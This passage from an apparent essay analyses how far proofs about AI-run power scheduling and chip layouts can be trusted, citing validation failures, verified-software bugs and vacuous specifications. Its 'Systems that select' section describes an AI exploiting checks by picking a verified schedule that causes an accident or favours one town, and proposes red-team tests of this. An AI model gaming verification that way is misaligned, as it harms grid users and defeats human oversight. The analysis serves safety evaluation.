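Even moderate carryover can leave a question unanswered. In an experiment in Columbus, customers' devices responded to changing electricity prices, and the researchers pushed the devices to their limits every other day. According to *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2017), every day normally included an experiment or the recovery from one. The researchers therefore couldn't directly check whether recovery explained the remaining errors in their model.

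To measure lasting effects such as layoffs, it would be better for utilities to adopt the system in a random order, so that researchers can compare early adopters with those still waiting. But there are far fewer utilities than days. By the formula, a comparison with ten utilities in each group would reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.25 standard deviations.

### Comparing predictions with operating records

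Researchers can also compare the world model's predictions with what later happened, which requires no experiment. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated a major outage in western North America with the standard model of the region's grid. The results did not match the recordings, and the researchers had to extend the model and change its data before the simulation came close to them.

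Models of newer equipment have been no better. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, describes a 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas, that affected about 1,700 megawatts of solar and similar plants. None of the plants' models could reproduce how the plants behaved during it. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* reports that NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, analyzed ten major events in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output. The models owners submitted didn't match the plants' actual behavior. In addition, 66% of owners had chosen protection settings that limited a plant's ability to stay connected more than the equipment required.

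These errors are mostly about equipment that the models include. To find unmodeled influence, researchers could check whether the model's errors depend on which passing schedule the grid used. Suppose the model predicts that each plant will fail on 1% of days (an invented figure). If plants fail on 2% of days in the months after schedules that ran them hard, but on 1% of days after other schedules, then something outside the model, such as postponed repairs, probably links the schedules to the failures. The comparison is most convincing if a coin toss decided which schedules the grid used.

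This method works only for quantities that somebody records. NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* found that many plant owners didn't have the requested data readily available, and several large ones had trouble obtaining even basic controller settings. Records of postponed repairs or complaints from neighbors are probably even less complete. To estimate the deployment effect, a utility also has to start keeping such records before it installs the AI system, so that it has a baseline.

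### Where verified systems have failed

Software offers the best record of how systems with proofs fail, because people have been verifying programs for decades. For each failure, investigators can check whether the cause lay inside or outside the part the proof covered.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They also looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

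One of the three systems, Chapar, assumed a reliable network, but the network could deliver a message twice, and the server might then overwrite new data with old. In another, IronFleet, a tool misread the proof software's output when part of that software crashed, and reported that any program had passed verification, even one that asserted something false.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at 555 bugs that users and developers had reported over one year in four unverified systems, and found that 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users, but the contrast suggests that the proofs worked.

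A study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, supports the same conclusion. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers. One of these compilers, CompCert, had been partly verified by mathematical proof. They found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified part. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's model of a processor omitted a 16-bit limit on one of the numbers in an instruction. After the main developer extended the verified part, tests using about six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

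*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) also traces CompCert's bugs to its specification and to trusted but unverified parts. It recommends checking the compiler's model of the processor against real hardware, which is like inspecting a solar farm's protection settings.

In 2026, AI agents built a data compression program and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes more than 105 million automated tests of this program. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a memory error in the underlying software that runs it and a crash in a file reader that nobody had verified.

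However, some faults lie in the proof itself. In a dispute with Cryspen, the developer of a verified cryptography library, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two bugs in a specification and one in a correctness proof that the documentation describes as complete. The program that checks proofs can also be faulty. The release notes for Lean (2026), a widely used proof language, describe a fix for a flaw that could have let a malicious program pass off a false statement as proved. Such a flaw would be serious in a gatekeeper that has to withstand a capable AI system.

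Specifications may be the weakest part of verification. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found significant errors in the specifications of code that others had already verified, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires that the result not be negative. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and the proof that it meets its specification is still correct.

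Vempaty and colleagues measured how often AI-written programs pass verification but do the wrong thing. On two sets of programming tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, even though an extra check had confirmed that each proof referred to the specification. They treat these figures as a proxy for how often specifications miss what the user wanted, since a failed test can have other causes. The tasks were small and precisely described, so specifications for a power grid might well miss more.

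These studies are good evidence that p, the risk the proof bounds, can be very low in practice, and that most failures have other causes. They are weaker evidence about omitted variables. In most of the bugs, as with the wrong voltage thresholds in Spain, the model included the network or the processor but described it wrongly. The studies also covered only software faults, not effects such as whether a verified compiler changed how many testers a company employs.

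The counts give shares of bugs but not bug rates, because nobody knows how many hours of use they cover. The shares are uncertain too: if Fonseca's 16 bugs were a random sample, finding none in the verified protocols would still be compatible with a true share of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. A similar study of verified power schedules or chip layouts would be the most relevant, but nobody seems to have published one.

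### How strong an omitted effect would have to be

If engineers can't measure an omitted effect, they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to invalidate the guarantee. For effects that feed back into the grid, they can use the small-gain condition from control theory, which requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below 1.

Suppose that for every megawatt of capacity that fails, the schedule makes up for it by running 4 megawatts of other plants hard. For every megawatt that runs hard, owners postpone repairs and another 0.1 megawatts fails later. (These numbers are invented.) The product of the two gains is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If 60 megawatts fail for unrelated reasons, the total failed capacity x satisfies

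x ≤ 60 + 0.4x, and therefore x ≤ 60 / (1 − 0.4) = 100 megawatts.

As with the repeated gains in AI computing, the calculation gives no limit if the product is 1 or more.

Suppose the proof covers failures of up to 150 megawatts. The guarantee then holds as long as the product of the two gains is at most 0.6, because 60 / (1 − 0.6) = 150. With the first gain fixed at 4, the second, estimated at 0.1, would have to exceed 0.15 to break the guarantee. Engineers can then check whether maintenance records rule out a value above 0.15, which is much easier than finding the exact value or understanding why owners postpone repairs.

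The condition is cautious because it uses the size of each effect but not its direction. Consumers who use less power when the price is high usually stabilize the system, but the calculation counts their response as if it could amplify the problem. A loop that fails the condition may therefore be harmless.

It can also be too optimistic if engineers overlook a loop or underestimate a gain. Ten loops with a gain of 0.08 each add up to 0.8, which can multiply a disturbance by five, though each loop looks unimportant on its own. Thresholds can also hide a gain. The German solar inverters set to switch off at 50.2 Hz would have shown a gain of about zero on ordinary days. The gains have to hold for disturbances as large as those the proof covers, and ordinary records rarely include disturbances that large.

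This calculation omits harm that never feeds back into the grid, such as an injury at a plant. To account for such harm, someone would have to directly bound r, the risk from routes outside the model.

### Showing that harm is rare

If harm has probability q each day and the days are independent, the chance of n days without harm is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals 5% when q ≈ 3/n, so n days without harm show with 95% confidence that the daily rate is at most about 3/n. To show that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a grid would have to run for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without harm. If harm occurred once, even by chance, the test would have to last about 130 years.

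A hundred grids could provide 30,000 days of data in ten months. But grids that use the same AI system also share the omissions in its world model, so their results aren't fully independent. And if an effect takes three years to appear, ten months of data from a hundred grids won't include it.

Researchers can shorten the test considerably by studying the steps that lead to harm, which are more common than the harm itself. Suppose the schedule causes an owner to postpone a repair on 1 day in 100, and 1 postponed repair in 100 injures somebody. The schedule would then cause 1 injury in 10,000 days. Three years of records on one grid would contain about 11 such postponements, enough for a rough estimate of how often they happen. Data on how often a postponed repair leads to an injury could come from plants elsewhere. However, this method covers only routes to harm that someone has thought of.

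### Systems that select

All these estimates are averages over the schedules in the grid, so the influence could be larger than they indicate if a system selected schedules to produce an omitted effect.

Suppose one passing schedule in a million is certain to cause an accident and the others are harmless. A lottery that picks a schedule every day has only about a 3% chance of picking the bad one in 82 years, so the trial would very likely end without an accident. A system that knows which schedule is bad can use it on the first day. Even with only 1,024 passing outputs and a tested average of 1 in 10,000, the N × m bound allows a worst case of about 10%.

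Selection can matter even when a system doesn't aim at harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models, notes that optimization can favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 1,000 schedules all leave the same voltage margin, but the model's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 kilovolt. Comparing predictions with records from randomly chosen schedules would show no bias, because those estimates are right on average. But the schedule that looks best will have, on average, 3.2 kilovolts less margin than the model predicts.

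A better test would be to have a capable AI system try to exploit the choice. Researchers could ask it to give one town as many night shifts as possible, using only schedules that pass verification, and count the night shifts that result in a simulation that includes the crews. The result would be a lower bound on the choice effect, because a stronger system might achieve more. For payments, ordinary software that was not designed to exploit the choice has already produced a lower bound. Its near-optimal schedules for one large test case differed by several million dollars in what consumers paid for energy.

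### Results that should change people's minds

The claim that power scheduling has negligible influence outside the model would be in doubt if a randomized trial found clearly different overtime or failure rates under two rules for choosing among verified schedules, or if an AI system managed to favor one town or plant owner without failing a check. A single well-run trial would be enough to refute the claim for that grid. The payment studies have already refuted it for markets with the standard pricing rule.

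For chips, the equivalent would be a fault that sign-off missed and that is more common in finished chips with AI layouts than in those with human layouts. If several generations of chips with AI layouts show no such fault, that should reassure people who worry about unmodeled physics, but not people who worry about faster AI development.

People who expect a large influence should choose the omitted variables they care about before a trial begins. They should then become much less worried about the choice effect if long trials on several grids rule out differences above 0.1 standard deviations in those variables, and if strong AI systems achieve little when they try to exploit the choice. To be reassured about the deployment effect, they would also need to see that, five years later, utilities that adopted the system early still have about as many engineers as the others and can still schedule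 their plants without it. A trial that merely finds no significant difference shouldn't persuade them, because a trial that is too short will usually find none.
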